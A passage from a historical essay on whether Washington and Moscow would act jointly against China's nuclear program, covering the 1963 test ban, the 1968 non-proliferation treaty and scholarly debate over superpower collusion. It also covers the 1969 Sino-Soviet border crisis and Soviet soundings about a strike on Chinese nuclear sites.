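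This may help explain why Dobrynin did not take up even Bundy's modest offer of an exchange of views. The Soviets had already withdrawn their technicians and had no influence left in Beijing to lend to a joint appeal. Any plan from the talks that could stop the bomb would probably have required force. Hughes doubted that Moscow would use force unless China became so aggressive, and its weapons so advanced, that they threatened Soviet security. By then, he thought, Moscow would probably have renounced the 1950 treaty and made common cause with Washington.

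### What Moscow would have risked by agreeing

If Khrushchev had privately told Harriman that the Soviet Union would stay out of an American attack on China, he would have had to rely on the United States to keep the secret, even though it gained from the Sino-Soviet split. When Hailsham said on 15 July that he hoped the Chinese would come round to the Soviet view of nuclear war, Khrushchev replied that capitalists were happy to see the two countries disagree. Stewart Alsop's magazine article that autumn suggested that the White House was not good at keeping such secrets.

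Moscow would then have shared the blame for an attack it did not control. If the bombers missed an important plant, as they would have missed Jiuquan in 1963, China might still have built its bomb and would have had a reason to aim it at the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was also more exposed to Chinese retaliation than the United States, which lay across the Pacific, because it shared a land border thousands of kilometres long with China. Halpern already counted that border among Soviet worries.

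If Soviet leaders had consented to the United States bombing one communist ally, they would also have found it harder to object when Washington threatened another, such as Cuba. But no known Soviet statement from these years raises this objection, and Hughes did not think it was absolute. He could imagine Moscow, in the more distant future, tolerating or even privately encouraging limited American military action against China in Southeast Asia or the Taiwan Strait.

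According to the State Department, Khrushchev said on 26 July that Kennedy's speech at American University was the best by any president since Roosevelt. But he still distrusted American assurances about spying, which he compared to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone, and he would not allow a single inspector onto Soviet territory to check a test ban. Joint air strikes would have required the two militaries to share targets and plans, a far bigger concession than admitting a few inspectors.

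### September 1964

Some of these reasons had weakened by the time Bundy tried again. The split was fully public, Khrushchev had threatened China over the border, and Dobrynin could criticise Mao openly to an American. News of US–Soviet talks about China would have done less harm than in July 1963, although news that the two sides had planned an attack would still have been very damaging.

The low Soviet estimate of the threat and the lack of time most easily explain Dobrynin's answer. He expected a test at almost any moment and had dismissed it as militarily unimportant. To prevent it, Moscow would have had to agree to an attack within weeks. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him less than three weeks after the lunch, but nothing shows that Dobrynin knew Khrushchev was in trouble.

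### The missing documents

Almost everything known about these exchanges comes from the American side. Neither Zubok nor Burr and Richelson quote a Soviet record of Khrushchev's meetings with Harriman, a discussion of them in the Presidium (the Soviet party's ruling body), or any instructions to Dobrynin before his lunches with Bundy in 1963 and 1964. Zubok infers the fear he attributes to Khrushchev, introducing it with the words "it is easy to imagine".

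The cables between Beijing and Deng's delegation are missing too. They might show why Deng proposed breaking off the talks. Zubok finds it equally plausible that he was reacting to the Soviet open letter or to the progress of the test-ban negotiations. The cables might also show whether the Chinese suspected that Harriman had come to talk about them. Zubok thinks Deng must have had strict orders not to discuss the test ban, since he hardly mentioned it.

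Memoirs need checking against such records. Zubok found that Khrushchev's account of the 1956 crises gives the Chinese no part in the Polish events and presents the decision to send troops into Hungary as Khrushchev's alone. Soviet notes from the time, however, show Chinese leaders pressing him to keep troops there. Dobrynin's reports of the two lunches would be better evidence, and could show whether he had orders to avoid discussing China and whether he passed Bundy's offers on to Moscow.

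## What the two powers agreed on instead: the test ban and the non-proliferation treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on two treaties to keep other countries from getting the bomb, though they never acted together against China's nuclear plants. Washington, and probably Moscow too, hoped that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 would put pressure on China, but China tested a bomb anyway. By the time the two powers finished the non-proliferation treaty in 1968, they had accepted the Chinese bomb and were trying to prevent new ones elsewhere.

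### What the test ban prohibited

The test ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Countries may test underground if the radioactive debris stays within their own borders. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's official history of the Johnson years, both sides had come to accept that a ban in the other three environments needed no international control. But an underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In April 1963 the United States and Britain wanted seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

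Under the final text of the test ban treaty, a country may withdraw on three months' notice if events related to the treaty's subject endanger its supreme interests. The Soviets had proposed a looser clause. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that a promise meant nothing if a government could drop it for reasons unconnected with testing. He added that Moscow had given much the same justification when it resumed testing in 1961.

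The right to withdraw was also Washington's safeguard against a Chinese test. Shortly before the negotiators initialled the treaty, Kennedy and his advisers agreed that the United States would not withdraw just because China announced it would not sign. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records that they would "reconsider the situation" if China seemed about to test.

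### The attempt to isolate China

The test ban treaty, which opened for signature in August 1963, could embarrass China only if nearly every other country signed it, and most did. *A Reply to Peking* (1963), which the Soviet Government published on 21 September, counted more than 90 signatories and told the Chinese leaders that they had suffered a "serious moral and political defeat". It added that even governments that disliked the treaty, such as West Germany's, had signed for fear of isolation. By this account, the Chinese delegates at a meeting of Asian and African organisations in Nicosia could not prevent a resolution in favour of the treaty and did not dare to vote against it.

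Moscow was hardly a neutral judge, but China's friends felt the pressure too. Pakistan, then drawing closer to Beijing, told Chinese officials that it could sign with conditions if they wished, but that staying out altogether would cause "some legal and technical difficulties", according to a record held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

France was a bigger problem. Kennedy wrote to President Charles de Gaulle and mentioned possible American nuclear assistance, but de Gaulle would not join the test ban. Washington told Harriman to ask the Soviets not to comment on the French refusal. If they insisted, he was to warn them that the United States would have to make a similar statement about China. Washington was thus prepared to use the threat of public criticism of China to protect France, even while it hoped to isolate Beijing.

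### Why China refused

In earlier protests to Moscow, China had insisted that the Soviet government not accept any obligation on China's behalf to give up making nuclear weapons. Beijing called the test ban treaty a fraud. Zhou Enlai explained why to Kenyan visitors that September, as recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963). He said the three nuclear powers had given up atmospheric tests because they already had the data they needed, and that they could still test underground, build more weapons and use them. Countries without the bomb, he argued, would lose their chance to develop one and remain open to nuclear blackmail.

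Much of this was true. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped the superpowers develop new weapons. Zhou's claim that the MLF would let every NATO country get nuclear weapons was weaker, since Washington meant to keep a veto over firing them.

Beijing also accused the two powers of collusion. The State Department denied this on 15 August, and its spokesman called the treaty "international co-operation for peace and not collusion against anyone". He said that Washington and Moscow had no specific agreement on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. He was right about that, and Beijing was wrong to think the two powers had a secret deal. But the rest of his answer was misleading, because Kennedy had wanted such a deal, as the Chinese believed. A month earlier, Kennedy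 had told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would accept action against China's program.

On 31 July China had proposed its own alternative. The foreign ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* sets out a plan to destroy all nuclear weapons, close all foreign military bases, end all tests and hold a world summit. Washington was never going to close its bases in Japan and South Korea on these terms. Sinha's *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (1964), written for the Indian foreign ministry, dismissed the plan as a tactic to justify a Chinese bomb. Sinha had reason to be suspicious because India had fought China in 1962, but he also had good evidence. In October 1963 China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power", and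 a fairer test ban would not have met that ambition.

### Why the treaty could not stop China

China had not signed the test ban treaty, so it did not violate it by exploding its bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. The treaty set no penalty for staying out. It also came late, since the plant at Lanzhou produced weapon-grade uranium only five months after the signing. Rusk had predicted that a Chinese test would "destroy" the treaty, but the United States did not withdraw.

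The test ban treaty did not reliably keep even its members from acquiring a nuclear capability. Harriman had told Khrushchev that nobody could acquire one without testing in the atmosphere, but India signed the treaty, kept to it, and exploded its first nuclear device underground in 1974.

### How the MLF held up a broader agreement

The non-proliferation agreement that Washington and Moscow had discussed since 1962 would go further than a test ban. The nuclear powers would promise not to help others get the bomb, and all other countries would promise not to acquire one.

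Moscow still refused any agreement that permitted the MLF. According to the arms control agency's history, West Germany would not promise to forgo nuclear weapons until the MLF existed. Washington could not satisfy both while it pursued the plan. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed non-proliferation measures at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The proposals mainly gave Soviet diplomats a chance to attack the MLF publicly.

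American officials were also divided. In July 1965 the State Department drafted a telegram to American diplomats at NATO and in several allied capitals. The arms control agency supported informing the diplomats, in a background note, that non-proliferation policy was under review and might change, so they should not present existing positions as final. The agency's deputy director complained to Rusk that someone had cut the note without telling the agency, according to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

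CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by an American research organisation, credits the eventual solution to a US–Soviet agreement on NATO's nuclear arrangements, worked out between 1964 and 1966. Johnson gave up the MLF. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to transfer weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out a jointly owned fleet and gave Moscow its assurance against a German bomb. It did not require the United States to withdraw the bombs it already kept in Europe. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025) recounts that Washington began stationing them there in 1954, and West Germany was one of the host countries. Washington held that these weapons remained under American control, so no transfer took place.

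Historians give different reasons for Johnson's decision to give up the MLF. CNA stresses his wish to reduce the risk of nuclear war. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the making of the treaty, argues that he sacrificed the MLF to quiet opposition at home to the Vietnam War. Kennedy had considered trading the MLF for Soviet help against China, but the treaty Johnson got in exchange for it did not restrict China's weapons.

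### What the 1968 treaty conceded to China

The non-proliferation treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries fit this definition: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

The treaty's cutoff date for nuclear testing was a large concession for two governments that had spent years trying to deny China the bomb. If China joined, it could keep its weapons but would have to promise not to pass them on, not to help other countries build them, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Members that had not tested a weapon by the cutoff would have to give up the option of having one. The date also made sense, because no treaty was going to take away the weapons China already had, and classifying China as non-nuclear would only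 have guaranteed that it stayed out.

China did not join the non-proliferation treaty until 1992. Before then, it had no treaty obligation to refuse nuclear help to Pakistan, so the treaty did not address the danger that Henry Rowen had raised at the Pentagon in 1964.

### Was it collusion?

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the two superpowers did collude, though against would-be nuclear states in general. Some earlier writers had described the non-proliferation treaty as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers forced their rules on everyone else. Others saw it as a grand bargain, in which most states willingly gave up the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament.

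Coe and Vaynman combine these views in a game-theoretic model in which most states would rather forgo the bomb than live in a world where everyone has it. These states will forgo it only if they expect their neighbours to be held to the same rule. A few others want the bomb regardless, and someone has to coerce them. The superpowers can manage this if there are only a few such states, but they need to act together, partly to share the burden and partly because a rival might take advantage if one superpower punished an ally alone. Coe and Vaynman test the theory against how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and find that the evidence supports the theory.

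They also explain why the treaty came so late. In the 1950s each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its allies have the bomb. But France and China became much harder to manage as they acquired nuclear weapons, and both superpowers concluded that arming allies was a mistake. China fits this pattern, since Moscow had promised it a model bomb in 1957 and was trading insults with it by 1963.

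Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that since 1945 the United States has tried to "slow, halt, and reverse" the spread of nuclear weapons among both friends and enemies, and to limit the damage when that failed. He counts treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action as tools of this one policy. In his account, asking Moscow about action against Chinese nuclear sites and negotiating a treaty with the Soviets both served the same goal.

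*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017) collects responses to both arguments. The historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had agreed on the treaty's wording, but he disputes the reason. He argues that once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, both powers needed to make Europe less dangerous, and that meant settling the German question. For Moscow, "the main concern was Germany all along, not China". He cites a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974.

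The history of the negotiations supports Nuti on this point. Moscow had stopped helping China by 1960 and wanted a non-proliferation agreement by 1962, but it went without one for years rather than accept the MLF. A government chiefly worried about China would have had more reason to compromise. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) takes a similar view of American motives and treats arms control as a way for both superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance, beginning with Germany, that might lead to war.

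Gavin's argument has a different weakness. Julia Macdonald, a political scientist, observes in Maddux's forum that the list of inhibition policies is so long that it is hard to say what falls outside it. American officials, for example, promoted the MLF as a way to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, then dropped it to get a treaty against proliferation. If both decisions count as inhibition, the idea cannot explain why Washington switched from one to the other.

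Smaller countries also had more influence than the word "collusion" suggests. *Into the bargain* calls superpower cooperation "necessary but not sufficient" and finds that states without the bomb wrote some of their preferences into the text. The arms control agency's history has a section on nine "problem countries", including American allies such as West Germany, Italy and Japan, and a Soviet ally, Romania.

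### Why treaties were easier than a strike

Moscow and Washington were still rivals, and both treaties they signed required little trust. Each side could check most of the other's compliance with the test ban from outside its territory, because an explosion in the atmosphere leaves debris that aircraft can collect. The Soviet Union did not have to share target lists or admit American inspectors.

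Cheating or withdrawal by the other side would also have done limited harm. The two powers stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. When Moscow resumed in September 1961, the United States then resumed as well, and the Soviets gained a head start of some weeks or months. By contrast, a broken Soviet promise to stand aside from an air strike on China could have left Kennedy at war with both China and the Soviet Union.

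The non-proliferation treaty was harder to verify, but it mostly barred the superpowers from things they no longer wanted to do. After its experience with China, Moscow had little desire to give another ally the bomb. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that competition among suppliers helps nuclear weapons spread, and that the United States and the Soviet Union worked to thwart it. Each could do much of this by controlling its own exports and pressing its own allies.

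Khrushchev could also defend a treaty in public, unlike a plan to bomb China. In its September 1963 statement, the Soviet government pointed out that Chinese leaders had signed declarations by the world's communist parties in 1957 and 1960 calling for an end to nuclear tests.

The two powers later went somewhat further. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes joint sanctions and negotiations over the nuclear programs of Libya, North Korea and Iran, in which China, once the target of such efforts, sometimes took part. Russia and China have since opposed further pressure on North Korea and Iran, which has badly weakened the sanctions but has not left the United States in a war it had expected to fight with Russian help.

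## The Soviet soundings of 1969

In September 1964 Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance". Less than five years later, after deadly fighting between Soviet and Chinese soldiers on their border, a junior colleague at his embassy asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear weapons plants.

### The fighting on the border

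The men who removed Khrushchev, led by Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, at first hoped for better relations with Beijing, since Mao had despised Khrushchev personally. When the quarrel continued, they began to reinforce the border. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) counts 14 Soviet divisions there in 1965, only two of them ready for combat. In 1969 there were 27 to 34, about half of them ready, with some 270,000 to 290,000 men. A treaty of January 1966 let Moscow station troops in Mongolia, and from 1967 it deployed mobile nuclear missiles with a range of about 800 kilometres. China had more divisions, around 59, but they were lightly armed and had few vehicles.

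In their assessment for 1969, American commanders in the Pacific thought the Soviet build-up might be either a precaution against Chinese adventurism or preparation for a strike on China's nuclear and missile plants. They saw no matching Chinese build-up. The Nautilus Institute summarises the assessment in *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000).

Zhenbao, which the Russians call Damansky, is a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River in the Far East. Moscow held that an 1860 treaty put the border along the Chinese bank, while Beijing regarded that treaty as one of several that tsarist Russia had forced on a weak China. In January 1968 four Chinese died in a skirmish on another island nearby, and the Chinese army began to plan a reprisal. After Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia that August, Moscow claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries, and Chinese leaders feared that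 China might be next.

By late February 1969 Mao had approved an ambush on Zhenbao Island. On the night of 1 March about 300 Chinese soldiers crossed the ice, dug foxholes and ran a telephone line back to their own bank. The next morning 20 or 30 Chinese border guards marched towards the island in plain view, shouting Maoist slogans. A Soviet patrol came out to order them off, as it usually did. The front row of Chinese scattered, the row behind opened fire, and the men in the foxholes joined in. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001) puts the Soviet dead at some 50, though other counts are closer to 30. Official Chinese accounts still blame the Soviet side, but almost everyone else who has studied the incident thinks the Chinese planned it.

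Gerson argues that Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union by showing that China would fight. If so, Mao misjudged the Soviet reaction. Soviet leaders saw a government that had attacked a far stronger nuclear power, and they could not predict what it would do next.

On 15 March the two armies fought over the island again for nine hours, and the Soviets probably began it. They used at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers, fired about 10,000 artillery rounds, and deployed a new truck-mounted rocket launcher that they had never used in battle. The Chinese had some 2,000 men. Nobody knows how many died. The historian Thomas Robinson once estimated 60 Soviet and 800 Chinese casualties, and later 140 Soviet and 39 Chinese.

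Soviet rocket forces in the Far East stayed on alert until 20 March. On the day of the battle Mao told colleagues that China's nuclear bases should "be prepared for the enemy's air bombardment". This was three weeks before Soviet visitors were first recorded mentioning such an attack to Americans. Mao also told the army to stop fighting.

### What a strike would have had to destroy

An attack on Lanzhou in 1963 would have kept China from getting a bomb the following year, but by 1969 China had been testing bombs for almost five years. The CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten liquid-fueled, medium-range DF-2 missiles and a handful of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. The longer-range DF-3 missile was not yet in service. Mao had played down China's nuclear capability in November 1968, when he told E. F. Hill, an Australian communist leader, that China was "in a sense, still a non-nuclear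 power" and would have to fight any war with conventional weapons.

The program was still advancing, however. China carried out its first underground test on 22 September 1969, according to a State Department note, and exploded a thermonuclear device a week later. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon that the underground test mattered mainly because it showed the Chinese could now handle the technical difficulties.

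A Soviet strike in 1969 could still have been preventive, because China's arsenal had not matured. But the attackers would have had to destroy finished weapons, missiles and airfields along with the plants, as Robert Johnson had foreseen in 1964. In August 1969, State Department analysts doubted that Moscow could be sure of destroying every weapon. Missing a target would have been more dangerous than in 1963, because China might have fired any missile that survived. China also had a plutonium reactor running at Jiuquan by then, so destroying the Lanzhou plant would no longer have stopped production.

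In other respects the Soviet Union was better placed than the United States had been. Its engineers had helped plan the main Chinese plants, so it did not have to identify them from photographs. Its aircraft could fly from Mongolia, whose border is about 200 kilometres from Baotou.

The Soviet Union's proximity to China was also a disadvantage. Gerson finds that most Soviet military specialists did not expect nuclear retaliation, because they thought a first strike would leave China nothing to retaliate with. They worried instead about the Chinese army, which could threaten Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and the Trans-Siberian Railway. Chinese leaders also promised to answer any attack with a long guerrilla war. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote in his memoir that the thought of invasion by millions of Chinese made Soviet leaders "almost frantic". If this is right,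 the main deterrent to a Soviet strike in 1969 was China's capacity for a large ground war, which it already had in 1963, before it had a bomb.

### Threats and invitations

After the second battle, the Soviet government both threatened China and asked it to negotiate, often in the same week. On 15 March a Moscow radio station told listeners in Mandarin that Soviet rockets had a practically unlimited range and could carry nuclear warheads, and that Mao had no such weapons. Six days later Moscow radio denied that anyone had made a nuclear threat.

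Also on 21 March, Kosygin, the Soviet premier, tried to telephone Mao. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Mao nevertheless told Zhou Enlai the next day to prepare for negotiations at once. Moscow formally proposed border talks on 29 March, but Beijing did not answer. When Moscow asked again in April, the Chinese told it to "calm down a little".

Gerson suggests three reasons for the delay: Mao was busy with a party congress that lasted until 24 April, he found the crisis useful for uniting the party, and he did not expect a big war. Zhou called the Soviet deployments "an empty show of strength" in a memorandum of 3 April.

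China agreed on 11 May to talks about navigation on the border rivers. On 24 May it said it would discuss the whole border too, but only if Moscow first confirmed that the old treaties were unequal. Moscow had refused to do this in 1964 and still would not. In June Moscow proposed starting talks within two or three months, without addressing the demand.

That same month Soviet bomber units moved from the west of the country to Siberia and Mongolia, where they practised attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities. Moscow later put Vladimir Tolubko, until recently deputy commander of its nuclear missile forces, in charge of the Far Eastern Military District. China's ambassador in Paris remarked that the Soviets had sent their best rocket expert to the border.

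On 13 August Soviet troops with tanks and two helicopters ambushed a Chinese force at Tielieketi, on the edge of Xinjiang near Soviet Kazakhstan, and killed 38 of its soldiers. This was the worst fighting since March. Chinese leaders thought the country especially exposed in Xinjiang, which contained the Lop Nur test base. They could explain the battle of 15 March as revenge for the ambush of 2 March, but they had no such explanation for Tielieketi. In July four marshals whom Mao had asked to study the international situation had called a major Soviet attack unlikely in the foreseeable future. According to the historian Yang Kuisong, Mao had agreed with them, and the August attack surprised him.

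### The lunch of 18 August

Five days after the battle, William Stearman, a mid-level Vietnam specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau, had lunch in Washington with Boris Davydov. Davydov was second secretary at the Soviet embassy and a KGB officer. He asked "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations.

According to the memorandum Stearman wrote afterwards, Davydov argued that such an attack would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and discredit Mao and those around him so badly that discontented officers and party officials could take over. Davydov then rephrased his question, asking whether the Americans wouldn't try to take advantage of the situation if Beijing asked for their help after a Soviet strike.

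Stearman replied cautiously that he was "in no position to predict exactly what the U.S. would do", but that Washington would view a major conflict "with considerable concern" and would "most certainly want to keep out". Davydov also said that the attack in Xinjiang had been meant to show the Chinese "that they couldn't continue to get away with" provocations on the border.

Both of Davydov's arguments were weak. Robert Johnson had expected an American raid to delay China's program by four or five years at best, and by 1969 China had far more trained people to rebuild it. The prediction about Mao was a guess, and academic consultants told the State Department on 29 August that an attack might inflame Chinese nationalism and strengthen him. Soviet officials had less reason than most to expect a foreign attack to bring down a communist government, since the German invasion of 1941 had rallied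 much of their own country behind Stalin.

The second version of the question is more revealing because it shows that Davydov wanted to know whether the United States would stay out. He did not ask it to join in, share intelligence or put pressure on Beijing. Kennedy had wanted Harriman to find out much the same thing from Khrushchev in 1963, but Davydov and Stearman were far more junior, so either government could easily disown what they said.

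Stearman's promise that Washington would want to "keep out" was also ambiguous. He meant that the United States did not want to be drawn into a war, but someone in Moscow hoping for acquiescence could have read it as a hint that the Americans would not interfere.

### Other officials, other listeners

Other Soviet officials had raised the subject with Americans before Davydov did. Kosygin's son-in-law, Jermen Gvishiani, visited Boston with another Soviet official in early April. American intelligence learned that the two had spoken there of an eventual need to destroy China's nuclear arsenal, even if it took nuclear weapons. A few days after the lunch with Davydov, Stearman drafted a cable asking several American embassies to listen for similar questions.

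Two reports soon arrived, and Burr has published both. In Tehran, the Soviet military attaché, Major General Sergei Krakhmalov, said that Moscow "would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons" if the Chinese attacked with major forces. Burr thinks the conversation suggests that some Soviet officers hoped Washington would side with them against Beijing. In New York, Shevchenko, who then worked at the United Nations, told the American diplomat Michael Newlin that the Chinese were wrong to expect a Soviet compromise and to think that Moscow would not use nuclear weapons "larger-than-tactical" in size.

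Both remarks were alarming. Krakhmalov was describing how the Soviet Union would respond to a Chinese invasion. Moscow could have said this, as any nuclear power with a long land border might, without planning to attack Lanzhou or Jiuquan first. Shevchenko was talking about how far Moscow would go in a war. Neither man is on record as asking, as Davydov did, what Washington would do about a strike on the nuclear sites.

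The Soviet leadership did put that question to others. Gerson lists approaches to the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy during the summer. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had also been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe how they would react. He did not mention that Moscow had asked the United States. British diplomats were hearing similar stories. According to the catalogue site History Commons, a contemporary Foreign Office file records discussions with American officials about a possible strike, a report that a junior Soviet diplomat in Washington had asked about one, and an account of a Soviet major in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, who warned his audience that war might come.

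Moscow may have approached the Australian communists because their party had links to Beijing. Their reaction alone would have been of little use, since nothing they did could have affected an air strike. The Soviet message worried the party's leaders enough that they wrote to other communist parties about the danger of war. Maurice Schumann, the French foreign minister, told Nixon in September that the choice of these listeners showed how far Moscow would go to let Beijing know that it "meant business".

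The most public signal was an article in the London *Evening News* on 16 September by Victor Louis, a Soviet citizen who wrote for Western newspapers and had close connections to the KGB. He wrote that Soviet nuclear forces were undoubtedly aimed at Chinese nuclear facilities, and that Moscow preferred rockets to manpower. Whether Moscow would dare to attack Lop Nur, he wrote, was a question of strategy, "and so the world would only learn about it afterwards". He added that he had noticed no preparations for war in Moscow.

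Louis named the test base, the best-known Chinese nuclear site, which a newspaper reader in London or Beijing would have recognised. An informed planner would have started elsewhere, because an attack on the base would have left untouched the more important plants, which produced uranium, plutonium and warheads.

### At Beijing airport

The Soviet and Chinese premiers, Kosygin and Zhou, had met at Beijing airport on 11 September, five days before the article. Kosygin had been in Hanoi in early September for the funeral of Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and had asked his hosts to pass on a request to see Chinese leaders. Mao hesitated for several days. By the time he agreed, Kosygin had reached Soviet Central Asia on his way home, and he turned back to fly to Beijing.

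The Chinese feared that Kosygin's plane might be carrying commandos, because Soviet forces had seized Prague airport in 1968 with soldiers hidden on an apparently ordinary flight. Mao had troops moved to Beijing airport as a precaution.

Zhou began with the "rumours" of an attack on China's nuclear sites and asked what Moscow intended. He said the Soviets knew how small the Chinese arsenal was and that China, busy with its own upheavals, had no wish for war. But if they destroyed its nuclear bases, China "would consider itself at war" and "would fight to the bitter end". Even a technically successful strike would leave Moscow with enormous political problems for decades.

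Kosygin assured Zhou that the Soviet Union did not want war. But when Chinese leaders went through the minutes, they noticed that he had never ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior Soviet officials had met Kosygin when he landed at home, and took this as a sign that he had not been speaking for the government. After Louis's article appeared, Mao and Lin Biao, the defence minister, decided that the visit had been a smokescreen, like the Japanese diplomacy that preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

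On 18 September Zhou wrote to Kosygin to confirm what they had discussed. He included a mutual promise that neither side's forces, "including nuclear forces", would attack the other. In his reply of 26 September, Kosygin proposed a date for talks and did not mention nuclear weapons. Zhou agreed to talks and suggested 20 October.

### The war scare

The Chinese leaders remained worried after agreeing to talk. Lin expected an attack on 1 October, China's national day. He ordered aircraft dispersed from the airports around Beijing and obstacles placed on the runways. He also proposed emptying a reservoir so that the Soviets could not flood the area by bombing its dam, but Zhou pointed out that emptying it would also flood dozens of communities.

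When 1 October passed without an attack, Lin and Mao concluded that it would come with the Soviet delegation, perhaps as a nuclear weapon aboard its plane. Most of the leadership left the capital in the middle of the month, with Mao going to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou. On 18 October Lin issued orders that included "launching preparations" for China's nuclear missiles, without Mao's prior approval. Gerson describes this as the only time China has put its nuclear forces on combat alert. The order covered the DF-3, which was not yet operational, so Lin, the defence minister, apparently did not know which missiles were operational. He stayed awake until the Soviet plane had landed.

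China's isolation also contributed to the scare. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within his own party, China had recalled almost all its ambassadors, and it had only begun to send them back in May. Its leaders had few people abroad who could tell them how seriously to take a newspaper article. Mao and Zhou also did not know what Washington thought, and suspected that the Americans were supporting Moscow or waiting for the two communist powers to fight so that the United States could join the winning side.

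### Was there a plan?

Soviet officials may have been preparing to attack China and looking for acquiescence, threatening an attack to make China negotiate, or doing both. Burr leaves the question open and hopes that Soviet archives or the memories of former officials will eventually settle it.

The most dramatic evidence of a plan is Shevchenko's claim in his memoir that, after the ambush of 2 March, the Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use multi-megaton bombs without restriction and "once and for all get rid of the Chinese threat". Nikolai Ogarkov, another senior officer, objected that such an attack would mean world war. He thought a smaller strike with a few weapons was also dangerous, because it could not destroy a country of China's size and the Chinese would fight on.

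This is not evidence for the attack Davydov described, because Grechko proposed in the spring to devastate China, while Davydov asked in August about a strike on nuclear installations. Shevchenko was also an unreliable witness to his own part in the crisis. Burr notes that he appears much less hawkish in the memoir than in the American report of what he said to Newlin that September. He may have been just as selective about other people. Still, the argument he describes is plausible, and Grechko's reported view makes it easier to believe that the general staff studied some kind of attack.

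The Soviet Union also made military preparations. The bombers that moved east in June had practised the kind of mission needed to attack China's nuclear sites, and in late August American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying. Air forces sometimes ground their aircraft to get them ready for an operation. Yet a government that only wanted to frighten China would have done these things too, and Soviet officials had invited foreign journalists to the border to see the reinforcements. The American embassy in Moscow expected the Soviet authorities to be doing more to prepare their own public if an attack were near.

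Gerson concludes that Moscow made the threats and approached other governments to get China to negotiate. He finds no evidence that it seriously considered a nuclear strike. American intelligence came to a similar view in 1971, and Schumann had told Nixon in 1969 that the Soviets wanted to "scare China stiff". The record of the spring and summer supports this reading. Moscow kept proposing talks from March onwards, accepted low-level talks about rivers when it could get nothing better, and sent its premier to Beijing as soon as Mao agreed to the visit.

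Gerson's conclusion is narrower than it may look, though, because Davydov had not said what kind of weapons the Soviet Union would use. Gerson thinks Moscow may have looked more seriously at a conventional attack, which the CIA considered the most attractive of the Soviet Union's military options.

Moscow's choice of Washington is also harder to explain as a threat. Gerson thinks Moscow almost certainly wanted the governments it approached to tell Beijing. The Australian communists could do that, but the United States had no embassy in Beijing, and its ambassadorial talks with the Chinese in Warsaw had lapsed. For Davydov's question to reach Mao, someone in Washington would have had to leak it. Helms came close to doing so nine days later, but the Soviets could not have counted on that. A general planning an attack, however, would have needed to know how the Americans would react.

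Davydov's question to Stearman over lunch looks more like an early inquiry, made before anyone had decided whether to attack, than a last check before an attack. A government about to start a war with China would have wanted a better answer than Stearman could give. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, could have asked Kissinger, but none of the American records that Burr published shows him doing so that summer.

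The inquiry most likely had both purposes. Soviet planners probably had an attack on the nuclear sites among their options, and officials who wanted talks could use that option to frighten Beijing. An inquiry in Washington would have helped the planners if the Americans answered it, and the officials who wanted talks if the Americans leaked it. No available evidence shows that the leadership had approved an attack, or that it held back because of what Stearman said.

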